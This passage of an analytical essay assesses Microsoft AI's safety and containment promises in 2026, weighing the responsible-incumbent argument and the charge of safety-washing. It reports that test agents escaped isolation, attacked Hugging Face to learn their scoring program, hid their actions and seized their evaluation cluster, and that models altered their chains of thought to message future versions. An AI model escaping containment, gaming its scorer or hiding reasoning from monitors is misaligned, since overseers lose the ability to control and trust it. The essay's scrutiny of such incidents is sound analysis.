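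The companies do differ here, since Microsoft tells its models in its draft Code of Conduct that they are not conscious. But the difference is smaller than Suleyman makes it sound, because Anthropic also tells Claude in its constitution not to resist correction or shutdown, even when it disagrees. Both companies want a model that people can switch off. They disagree about which kind of training is more likely to produce one, and nobody has good evidence on that yet.

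Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the opposite complaint. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published on 25 November 2026, reported a dispute over whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent systems. Amodei denied wanting this and accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (*Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, Ya Libnan, 2026). Suleyman publicly agreed with him (*Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin, 2026), though presumably about human control and not about the accusation against rival executives.

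Amodei's complaint is about half right when applied to Microsoft. The company has gone beyond slogans by building permissions, logs and approval steps into its agents. But Copilot Cowork relies mostly on models from Amodei's own company for its reasoning, and Microsoft has not yet trained any model on its Code.

The companies' records don't settle the matter either. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents hacked into other organisations' systems, and no comparable incident involving Microsoft's MAI models is widely known. But Microsoft's general models were six to ten months behind theirs in June 2026, so the lack of known incidents may only mean that its models were not yet good enough at hacking to cause the same trouble.

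The argument also depends on whom Microsoft would displace. Constantin notes that in June 2026 Suleyman said he wanted to "eliminate" what Microsoft pays Anthropic for its models. So the first company to lose business to Microsoft's models might be the one with the strongest reputation for safety. Microsoft would have a better case if it overtook Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was the only prominent dissenter when other companies talked about slowing down. Suleyman has not said which developers he thinks the world would be better off without.

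The history of AI companies is a reason to be more sceptical of this argument. The founders of OpenAI thought they would be more careful than Google, and the founders of Anthropic thought they would be more careful than OpenAI. Each group may have been right, but each also added another competitor.

### The Hugging Face attack and the call to slow down

The events of 2026 are the best available test of whether a leading company can use its position to make other companies safer. They began with a containment failure at OpenAI.

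Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone outside the test. According to TechRadar, they got past the restrictions meant to isolate them while working on their assigned task. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

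*Satya Nadella's AI safety plan* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the agents also tried to hide what they had done. Christiano points out that they took over the computer cluster running their own evaluation, and he thinks the episode followed nearly the same course as an AI's attempt to seize power would. The differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim for complete control.

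The attack supports Suleyman's view that limits must hold even when a model's aims are wrong. It is also uncomfortable for Microsoft, which owned about a quarter of OpenAI and sold its models.

In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. On 12 September, a few days later, Amodei published a plan to slow AI development. Herrera describes its three parts:

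- Anthropic would give independent evaluators permanent access, at the level of an employee, to check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards that limit how fast they make unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with measures that serve everyone, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

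Anthropic could do only the first of these alone. President Trump brushed the proposal aside and called the predictions of AI doom exaggerated.

### What Anthropic's influence has achieved

Anthropic has been at or near the frontier for years and says safety is the reason it exists, so if the influence premise holds for any company, it should hold for Anthropic.

Anthropic has had some success. Most leading developers now have a safety framework like the one it published in 2023. After Amodei's plan appeared, Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. By 19 November OpenAI had some evaluators in place, although the blogger Zvi, in *AI #195*, calls them "somewhat embedded". The leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft also echoed Amodei's call to slow down, according to The Information's *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?*. A company with a mediocre model probably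 would not have got that response.

Most of what Anthropic's rivals have copied was fairly easy to adopt, however. They have published documents and let in some evaluators, but new models have kept coming out. Zvi lists a new Claude model, Fable 5.2, and two new versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 among the releases of the weeks before 19 November. Anthropic had asked the industry to slow down two months earlier but was still releasing more capable models itself. Amodei could truthfully say that he had proposed a joint slowdown, not a solitary one.

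The race has also influenced Anthropic. Its 2023 framework committed it to pause if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the framework in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This follows from the responsible-incumbent argument. If the point of being at the frontier is to keep less careful companies from leading, then a pause that lets them lead defeats the purpose. But a company is most likely to need a pause in a close race, which is also when Anthropic would be least likely to take one under the new policy. Anthropic might still be more careful than its rivals in many smaller ways, but it no longer has a firm commitment to pause, the step that would hurt it most.

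Suleyman's promise to stop resembles the pledge that Anthropic gave up. Microsoft has so far had little reason to regret making it, because the company is in sixth place and has no lead to lose by pausing. If Microsoft reached the frontier, it would face the same pressure as Anthropic, with a shorter record of caring about safety. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so both companies now have public shareholders. Anthropic's shares fell below their opening price within a week.

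Anthropic might also have been able to influence the industry without building frontier models. Coxon got the industry's attention by leaving Anthropic, which suggests that influence doesn't require continuing the work. But people listened to him partly because he had worked there, so his case doesn't show that an outsider could have done the same. Christiano works on safety from a research centre that does not compete to build frontier models, and also sits on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

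Governments can test models without building any. Britain's AI Security Institute examines leading models before release, but only under voluntary agreements. In the autumn of 2026, Trump asked American developers to stop sharing unreleased systems with the institute, and Anthropic kept British officials from examining its newest model, according to ITPro's *Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules*. Trump has reportedly reversed the request. The episode is good evidence for a limited form of the influence premise, that whoever builds a model decides who can examine it, at least until a law governs access.

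### What the argument is worth to a company that is behind

Nobody at Microsoft seems to have defended the last premise, that the influence is worth the added speed. In his essay announcing the superintelligence team, Suleyman writes that Microsoft wants to keep humanity in control "while at the same time accelerating" progress on the world's problems, which assumes that control and acceleration are compatible. Industry insiders told Mills that the race might be impossible to reconcile with safety (*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, 2026).

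A simple calculation shows what the premise requires. Let *r* be the amount by which a company's entry raises the risk of disaster, *q* the chance that the company is in the lead when it matters, and *d* the amount by which its leadership would then lower the risk. Ignoring any influence it has without leading, entry makes the world safer only if:

q × d > r

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, adding a fifth team of random ability raised the risk by about three percentage points. The table shows how much the company would have to reduce the risk in the cases where it led to offset that increase, and to offset a smaller one.

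| Chance that the company leads | Needed reduction if entry adds 1 point | Needed reduction if entry adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 20% | 5 points | 15 points |
| 10% | 10 points | 30 points |
| 5% | 20 points | 60 points |

Nobody knows the real values, but the table shows why the argument is stronger for a company that is already ahead. A company with an even chance of staying in front only has to be slightly safer than its rivals, while one with a one-in-twenty chance has to be far safer. Nothing in Microsoft's record suggests a difference of 60 points, or even 20.

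A defender of Microsoft could argue that *r* is tiny while the company is well behind, because the leaders hardly need to worry about it. If so, *q* is tiny too, and the argument gives almost no reason to compete or to abstain. The added danger grows as Microsoft nears the front, before anyone knows whether it will lead. Suleyman does want to reach the front, and wrote that he wanted his team to be "the world's best place to research and build AI, bar none".

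The harm from added speed also depends on how near the danger is. Christiano thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be about even, and that an out-of-control swarm of models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. He would probably slow down now, until companies and governments are able to slow down later. If he is roughly right, speeding up by even a few months is very dangerous. Someone who expects the danger in 2045 has much less reason to worry about one more competitor.

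The argument overlooks that a company that is behind can still influence the leaders by refusing to continue development. If Microsoft promised to join a pause, the leaders would have less reason to fear being overtaken during it. Microsoft could make that promise now, without first building a better model.

### Influence from distribution and computing power

Microsoft's strongest claim to influence rests on its business customers and computing power, and has little to do with its own models. As Albergotti notes, it dominates business software, and it offers other developers' models to those customers. Under its 2025 agreement with Anthropic, it committed to keep offering Claude across the Copilot family. It also supplies OpenAI and Anthropic with computing power worth tens of billions of dollars.

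In principle, Microsoft could use its control over access to hundreds of millions of Office users to demand better behaviour from AI developers. Before adding a model to Copilot, it could require the developer to share the results of tests for loss of control, admit outside evaluators and agree to report serious incidents within three days. A developer that wanted to reach those users would have to take such terms seriously.

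Satya Nadella's post of 10 October 2026 contains most of what those terms would need. He called for independent audits, quick disclosure of incidents and tamper-proof records of every meaningful action a model takes. He also advised companies not to rely on a single model for critical results, according to Business Today. That advice is sensible, and it suits Microsoft, which sells many developers' models. But The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake* points out that the post announced no product, company policy or proposal for regulation. Nadella did not say who would write the standards or how anyone would enforce them.

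Microsoft's ability to make demands is limited. The 2025 agreement made Claude available on all three of the largest cloud services, according to Microsoft's announcement, so Anthropic could lose Microsoft's business and still reach most companies. OpenAI has been free to sell through other clouds since April 2026. Computing power gives Microsoft less control than it seems to, because the company has already promised much of that power under contracts that may not let it suspend service over a safety concern. Microsoft would have the most leverage when it negotiates the next contract.

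Training its own models helps Microsoft use this influence. Engineers who have trained a large model are better at judging whether somebody else's tests are any good, and a threat to drop Claude from Copilot is more believable if Microsoft has a replacement. These are good reasons to have a strong model team, but not to pursue superintelligence, since a model that can run a spreadsheet and summarise meetings would serve both purposes.

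The Hugging Face attack gave Microsoft an obvious opportunity to use its position. Four months later, Nadella announced at Microsoft's Ignite conference that OpenAI's newest models were coming to the company's platform. Microsoft may have asked OpenAI for assurances in private. If it did, publishing them would put some pressure on other developers to offer the same.

### What Microsoft did in the autumn of 2026

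Most of what Microsoft's executives said that autumn favoured stricter oversight, but they committed the company to much less than they called for.

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's plan appeared, Suleyman told Herrera that it was time for the leading laboratories to coordinate, which he said "means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". This is weaker than what Amodei had offered, because an evaluator with an employee's access can examine the models directly instead of relying on what the company chooses to disclose. Suleyman said laboratories had floated the idea of embedded evaluators for years but still had to find a neutral third party, define the job, set a starting date and settle the details with regulators.

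These obstacles are real, but Anthropic had made its commitment without waiting for all the answers, and OpenAI soon had evaluators of some kind. Suleyman also declined to say whether Microsoft was involved in any forthcoming safety pact between the laboratories. He may have had legal reasons for keeping quiet, since AI executives have suggested that a coordinated slowdown would need government consent to avoid breaking American antitrust law.

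The government offered something milder on 29 September. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that sets out four layers of oversight, which Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking into other systems.
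2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports.

Nadella attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the accord, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed it, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. It is unclear whether Microsoft has joined since.

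Microsoft seems to have had little to lose by signing the accord, which has no penalties or timetable. The company already has internal controls and a board committee that reviews its AI policies. The outside auditor would have been the most demanding requirement, because under its own framework Microsoft brings in outsiders only where its experts think they are needed. Nvidia, which is mainly a chip maker, signed, so the accord wasn't only for companies that build frontier models, and that can't be why Microsoft didn't sign. Perhaps Nadella thought the accord too weak, or disliked signing a text that Zuckerberg had drafted, and either would be understandable.

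The decision is still awkward for anyone who defends Microsoft on the grounds that staying at the frontier lets it shape the rules. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the text includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A company that wants to shape the rules would normally want to be at those meetings.

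Two weeks later, in a BBC interview published on 12 October, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for tougher rules that would apply globally and include independent evaluators, compulsory incident reports, a duty to tell victims when a rogue agent breaks into their systems, and an "emergency brake". The Straits Times' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* reports his complaint that milk and washing machines face more safety rules than AI. Leong (2026), in *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI*, adds that Smith wanted the evaluators to inspect models before public release.

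Smith's call for binding rules was Microsoft's most useful contribution of the season. Such rules would also cover companies that refuse to sign anything, and they would reduce the disadvantage of being careful, because a rival could not gain by skipping the inspection. Asking for them took a little courage, since the US president was promising not to "stifle" the industry. Smith suggested that Britain should lead and hoped that Microsoft could help to "bring people together".

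But Smith had been making this kind of argument for years. Axios' *Microsoft's president calls for dialogue on AI* (2023) quotes him as saying in February 2023 that nobody could address advances in AI "without involving tech companies in the process". CNN's *Microsoft leaps into the AI regulation debate* (2023) reports that in May he told an audience including several members of Congress that the United States needed circuit breakers for AI systems that run critical infrastructure and a new agency to license the most advanced AI. The accounts of his 2026 interview mention no licences, so in one respect he asked for more in 2023.

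In 2023, Microsoft had no superintelligence team, and its contract with OpenAI still barred it from building AGI. Legislators listened to Smith's calls for regulation anyway, because he represented one of the largest technology companies in the world. This is probably the best evidence against the influence premise as it applies to Microsoft, and nothing suggests that the team has since made Smith more persuasive.

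By the end of November other companies had gone further than Microsoft in some respects. Amodei had proposed compulsory government checks and a power to block the release of dangerous models, according to Prime. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted the laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up. Suleyman's remarks about stopping came from an interview on the same day. A limit on capability would constrain Microsoft much more than a promise to stop when control fails, because outsiders could measure whether a model had crossed it. It would also restrict Microsoft less than OpenAI, since Microsoft's models have further to go before they reach any limit the leaders would accept. If Suleyman wants the laboratories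 to coordinate, he could start by agreeing to such a limit.

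## Whether the containment language is safety-washing

Microsoft's executives called for more restraint in 2026 than they committed the company to. Critics can call this safety-washing, or presenting work as safer, or a company as more careful, than it is for reputational or political gain. The charge doesn't fit everything Microsoft says about AI safety, because some of its rules are specific and a few have lost it sales. It better fits the promise to stop, because that promise has won Microsoft flattering headlines and does not seem to have required any sacrifice yet.

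### What safety-washing is

The term "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", the practice of making a company seem less harmful to the environment than it is. A company can safety-wash without anyone lying. Microsoft would be doing so if it used Suleyman's reputation to sell products that didn't follow his rules, even if he meant everything he said about containment.

Hypocrisy differs from safety-washing because a hypocrite breaks a standard he sets for other people. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic's Claude training could have a 'disastrous impact'* quotes Suleyman's view that developers should keep speculation about an AI's inner life out of training and have it "assessed and published separately for public review". If Microsoft refused to publish its own assessments of whether it can control its models, he would look hypocritical. It would be safety-washing if Microsoft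 also let customers believe that someone independent had checked those assessments.

A company can also try to be safe and fail. Microsoft had a control to stop Copilot Chat from summarising confidential emails, but a bug broke it, as the company confirmed. This would count as safety-washing only if Microsoft had advertised the control while knowing it was unreliable.

Praise is plain marketing when nobody would rely on it for safety. In December 2025 Suleyman said that Copilot's agent features, when they worked, were "the most magical thing you've ever seen", according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Executive Vows To Halt AI Work If It Imperils Humanity*. He also admitted that they didn't always get things right, which he probably would have left out if he were trying to make them look safer than they were.

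### Who makes the charge

The bluntest criticism is in *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith, 2026), an article on the news site Windows Latest. It contrasts Suleyman's view that AI improving AI is a dangerous capability with Microsoft's conduct, saying the company "hasn't hit the brakes as it puts AI agents on your Windows 11 PC".

Eric Hal Schwartz, writing for TechRadar, predicts that voluntary safety commitments will face their greatest test when keeping them becomes bad for business, and that companies may then ignore their safeguards for the money. He thinks independent evaluations and enforceable restrictions would make the commitments much stronger.

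The best-known complaint about slogans comes from Amodei, who accused rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He named nobody, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang, not Suleyman, as the rivals who had recently spoken up for human control. Amodei also competes with the people he was criticising, and CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he conceded Anthropic's approach to automating tasks was not fundamentally different from theirs. His complaint is therefore a useful description of the industry but weak evidence against Microsoft.

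### The technical meaning

AI researchers also use "safety-washing" for a problem with benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (2024) analyses safety benchmarks across dozens of models and finds that scores on many of them correlate strongly with general ability and the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore raise a model's "safety" score by making the model bigger, then announce progress on safety without having done any safety work.

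If five models rank in the same order on a mathematics test and on a test of whether they offer users false reassurance, the second test may mostly be measuring how capable the models are. A test of whether a model accepts an order to stop is less likely to have this problem, because greater capability doesn't obviously make a model more obedient and might make it better at finding ways around the order.

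The Humanist AI Evaluations that Microsoft AI is developing include both kinds of test. If Microsoft AI published an average score for all 15 behaviours, a more capable model could score higher without being any better at accepting shutdown. Publishing each score separately, next to the model's scores for general ability, would be better.

### Why costly acts are better evidence

Words are weak evidence of a company's intentions when a careless company would say the same thing as a careful one. Suppose an investor thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. She believes that 95% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones would promise never to build a system they couldn't control, because the promise is free and sounds good. After hearing it, she should put the chance that the company is careful at:

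0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%

Now suppose that 60% of careful companies would delay a profitable model over a safety problem, but only 10% of careless ones would. If she sees the company do this, the chance rises to:

0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.10) = 86%

The percentages are invented, but the difference between the two results doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. For the results to differ, the investor must be able to see the delay and the reason for it. Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 was this kind of act, since it let OpenAI release a popular chatbot first.

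This suggests four tests for a safety promise:

1. Is it specific enough for someone to show that Microsoft had broken it?
2. Does keeping it cost Microsoft anything?
3. Can outsiders check whether Microsoft has kept it?
4. Has it ever changed a decision?

A promise can fail the last test innocently, because the occasion to keep it may not have arisen.

### How specific the promises are

Microsoft's most specific promises about its own models are more than three years old. Microsoft (2023) published 14 voluntary commitments on 19 July of that year. It said that before training any highly capable model of its own, it would write a plan for keeping the model safe throughout. It also promised outside red-teaming before release, including tests for dangerous capabilities.

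These promises set a higher standard for Microsoft's own models than for the other AI it sells. For high-risk products, the testers had to be independent of the team that built the product but could be Microsoft employees. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft promised only to refer customers to OpenAI's own results.

"Highly capable" is somewhat vague, but not vague enough to exclude a flagship such as MAI-Thinking-1, so releasing even one such model without an outside tester would break the pledge. The pledge required little of Microsoft while its old contract with OpenAI limited what it could train. It became much more demanding when those limits ended in October 2025.

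Suleyman's promises since then have been more dramatic but less specific. His promise to stop covers any system with "the potential to run away from us", but he did not say how much potential would be too much. Any capable agent with internet access has some potential to escape control, so a strict reading would rule out much of what Microsoft is building. On a loose reading, Microsoft could carry on until a system had actually escaped.

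News coverage can make Microsoft's statements about containment sound firmer than they are. The News International reported in December 2026 that Microsoft executives had "established a firm boundary" on how much control to give AI. Suleyman had said that developers should not build what they can't align, which is an opinion about the whole industry and gives engineers no specific limit to apply. Microsoft benefits from the impression the article gives, although it didn't write the article.

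### What keeping them costs

In an essay about the draft Code of Conduct, Suleyman wrote that Microsoft would "happily trade some autonomy for control", as Tom's Guide reports. That trade would reduce Microsoft's revenue, because the company earns more from agents that work for longer without interruption. But Microsoft has given up little autonomy so far. The Code will not guide any model until 2027, and the company has meanwhile released Autopilot, its most independent agent yet.

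Suleyman's refusal to distil other developers' models has already slowed Microsoft down. Semafor's *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played* notes that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have used distillation to produce free versions of American models. His refusal is decent evidence that he will accept a delay for a principle, but safety is only part of the reason for it. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing ones, so Microsoft could not have copied the best models without breaking its suppliers' terms. In the same interview, Suleyman said that Microsoft had the resources "to make sure that we do catch up".

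Microsoft has also turned down business. Reuters reported in April 2019 that it had refused to sell facial recognition to a Californian law enforcement agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped. Microsoft thought the technology would wrongly flag women and members of minorities too often. In June 2022 it announced that it would withdraw tools that claimed to infer people's emotions, age and gender from their faces, because they did not meet its Responsible AI Standard. Nobody outside Microsoft could enforce that standard, but it still led the company to withdraw tools that customers were already using.

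A more recent example comes from Suleyman's own division. In October 2025, soon after OpenAI said it would allow erotica for adults, CNBC reported that Suleyman had ruled it out for Microsoft, saying "That's just not a service we're going to provide". Microsoft probably gave up little by doing so, because most of its customers are businesses that would not want erotica in Copilot.

These cases are good evidence that Microsoft will sometimes give up sales on ethical grounds. They are weaker evidence that it would do the same for containment, because none of the products was central to the company's plans. Facial analysis was a small part of Azure, while Suleyman's team exists to build frontier models.

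The public consultation on the Code required even less of Microsoft. But it gave critics a detailed text to attack, which a company interested only in its image might have avoided. The consultation will look much more valuable if Microsoft explains in the revised Code which criticisms it accepted and why it rejected the others.

### What outsiders can check

In 2023 Microsoft promised, among other things, to publish an annual report on how it manages AI. Anyone can confirm that it has done so every year since 2024.

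The pledge of outside red-teaming is harder to check. The obvious place to look is the documentation for each MAI model, including the technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 and the model cards for the smaller models. To show it kept the pledge, Microsoft would have to name or at least describe the outside experts, say what dangerous capabilities they tested for, and show that they finished before the release. Microsoft's own safety scores would not be enough, and neither would the blind comparison with Claude, because its raters judged the quality of the answers.

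It is unclear whether the MAI models meet this standard. A model card that didn't mention outside testers would be a bad sign, but it wouldn't prove that Microsoft had broken its word, because the company never promised to publish the results. Microsoft could settle the question by publishing a page for each model that lists the testers, the dates and a summary of their findings. It could also publish the safety plans, with sensitive details removed.

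Independent ratings of Microsoft's AI safety are surprisingly scarce for such a large company. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the best-known scorecard, but its edition of December 2025 graded eight developers and left Microsoft out. Two academic studies did include the company:

- *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping the promises they made to the US government in 2023. The average was 53%, and OpenAI came first with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where they averaged 17%.
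- The 2025 study of frontier safety frameworks that used 65 criteria scored 12 companies between 8% and 35%. It found that companies generally failed to say what level of capability would make them pause development.

The averages are weak evidence about Microsoft in particular, and the company has revised its framework since the second study. But the missing threshold for a pause is still a problem, because the 2026 framework defines no levels for loss of control.

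The most thorough outside review of Microsoft's conduct was about cybersecurity. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft ran for American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, investigated and concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It also found that Microsoft had published an incorrect explanation of how the hackers got in, realised the mistake by November 2023, and waited until March 2024 to correct it.

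This is relevant to containment for two reasons. A developer that can't keep intruders out of its systems can't be sure its models won't be stolen. And Microsoft left the public with a false impression about safety for months, until investigators with access to the company repeatedly asked about it. The company now considers security when it assesses its senior executives, so its culture may well have improved. But the episode is a good reason not to take its word for how well its controls work.

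### Have the promises changed a decision?

Microsoft's record before Suleyman arrived is mixed. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that the company had laid off its whole ethics and society team, which helped product designers put the company's AI principles into practice. The team had about 30 members in 2020 and seven by the end of 2022. According to Platformer, an executive had told the team that Nadella and Scott were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules for the whole company, and said it was still adding people to this kind of work. The layoffs suggest that speed mattered more to Microsoft than responsible AI at the time, but they don't show that the company gave up on it.

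The Bing case is worse because Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed that a joint safety board would review important releases. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India without waiting for the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used OpenAI's GPT-4. The company later admitted that some of them had included an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, although it approved them afterward.

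The tests were small, apparently did no harm, and took place before Microsoft made its 2023 commitments. Still, they are the closest known precedent for the situation the promise to stop is meant to cover. Microsoft was in a hurry to use a more capable model and went ahead without a safety review that would have delayed it. The public found out about a year and a half later, from someone who had left OpenAI.

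Microsoft has been quicker to change course when outsiders could see the problem. In May 2024 it announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes regular screenshots of a user's activity so that the user can search them later. Security researchers showed how easily an intruder could read the stored data, and within weeks Microsoft postponed the launch and made the feature optional. It cut off services to the Israeli defence ministry only after the Guardian reported on them. This pattern gives some reason to doubt its promise to stop, because only people inside the company would see a dangerous model in development.

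### The remarks of November 2026

Suleyman has said that AI improving AI is dangerous, but his own team at Microsoft AI uses AI to train AI. It trained the final version of MAI-Thinking-1 on answers generated by other models.

These methods are common, and people chose the problems and decided how long to train. The danger Suleyman describes would come instead from a system that ran the whole process and chose its own goals while people lost track of what it was doing. But there are many steps between these two cases, and each one that a developer hands over to AI makes the next model quicker to build.

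Other developers have not settled where to stop either. According to The Straits Times, Amodei thinks it would be unsafe for Claude to build one frontier model after another with full autonomy, but he did not say where to draw the line. Anthropic has told investors that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Suleyman could do better by saying which parts of training Microsoft AI will always leave to people, which would turn his warning into a commitment that staff could hold him to.

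Abhijith is right that Microsoft hasn't visibly slowed down. No case of Microsoft AI pausing a model over a safety problem has become public. But this is only weak evidence of carelessness while Microsoft's models are well behind the best. Suppose that one careful company in ten would have found a reason to pause models like Microsoft's, and that a careless company would never pause. If the investor started at 50%, seeing no pause would lower the chance that Microsoft is careful only to:

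0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 1.00) = 47%

If Microsoft had the world's most capable model, and half of all careful companies in that position would have paused, the same observation would lower the chance to 33%. The promise will therefore become easier to judge as Microsoft's models improve.

Microsoft sells other developers' models, and this has already given it an occasion to act on its containment doctrine. In September 2026 Suleyman told CNBC that OpenAI had found evidence of its models altering their own chains of thought to leave messages for future versions of themselves, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*. He called this "a pretty serious situation". Such tampering undermines the kind of monitoring that Microsoft AI's draft Code depends on, because people can't supervise a model by reading its reasoning if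 the model alters what they read. Yet two months later Microsoft announced that it would offer OpenAI's newest models.

The newest models may not have this problem, and Suleyman's promise doesn't cover them. But when Microsoft's AI chief says nobody should build what they can't control, many people will assume his company applies the same standard to what it sells.

### The scores

The table applies the four tests to Microsoft's main promises about its AI.

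| Promise | Specific? | Costly to keep? | Can outsiders check? | Has it changed a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report on responsible AI (2023) | Yes | Slightly | Yes | Evidence missing |
| Outside red-teaming of its own highly capable models (2023) | Yes | Moderately | Only if Microsoft publishes the results | Evidence missing |
| Responsible AI Standard | Partly | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes, for facial analysis in 2022 |
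| Models accept shutdown (draft Code, 2026) | Yes | Moderately | Partly, once a model follows the Code | Not yet, because it starts in 2027 |
| Limited autonomy (2025) | No | Yes, if Microsoft sets a firm limit | Partly, by using the products | No public example |
| Stop if control fails (2025 and 2026) | No | Very | Almost never | No public example |

The promises that would require Microsoft to give up the most are also the vaguest and the hardest to check. A safety-washing company would probably make promises like these, but so would a sincere one, because it is much easier to write a precise rule about an annual report than about a kind of system nobody has built. The test is whether Microsoft makes these promises more precise as its models approach the frontier. It could start with the disclosures to third parties that Suleyman described to Herrera, which don't require any other laboratory's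 agreement.
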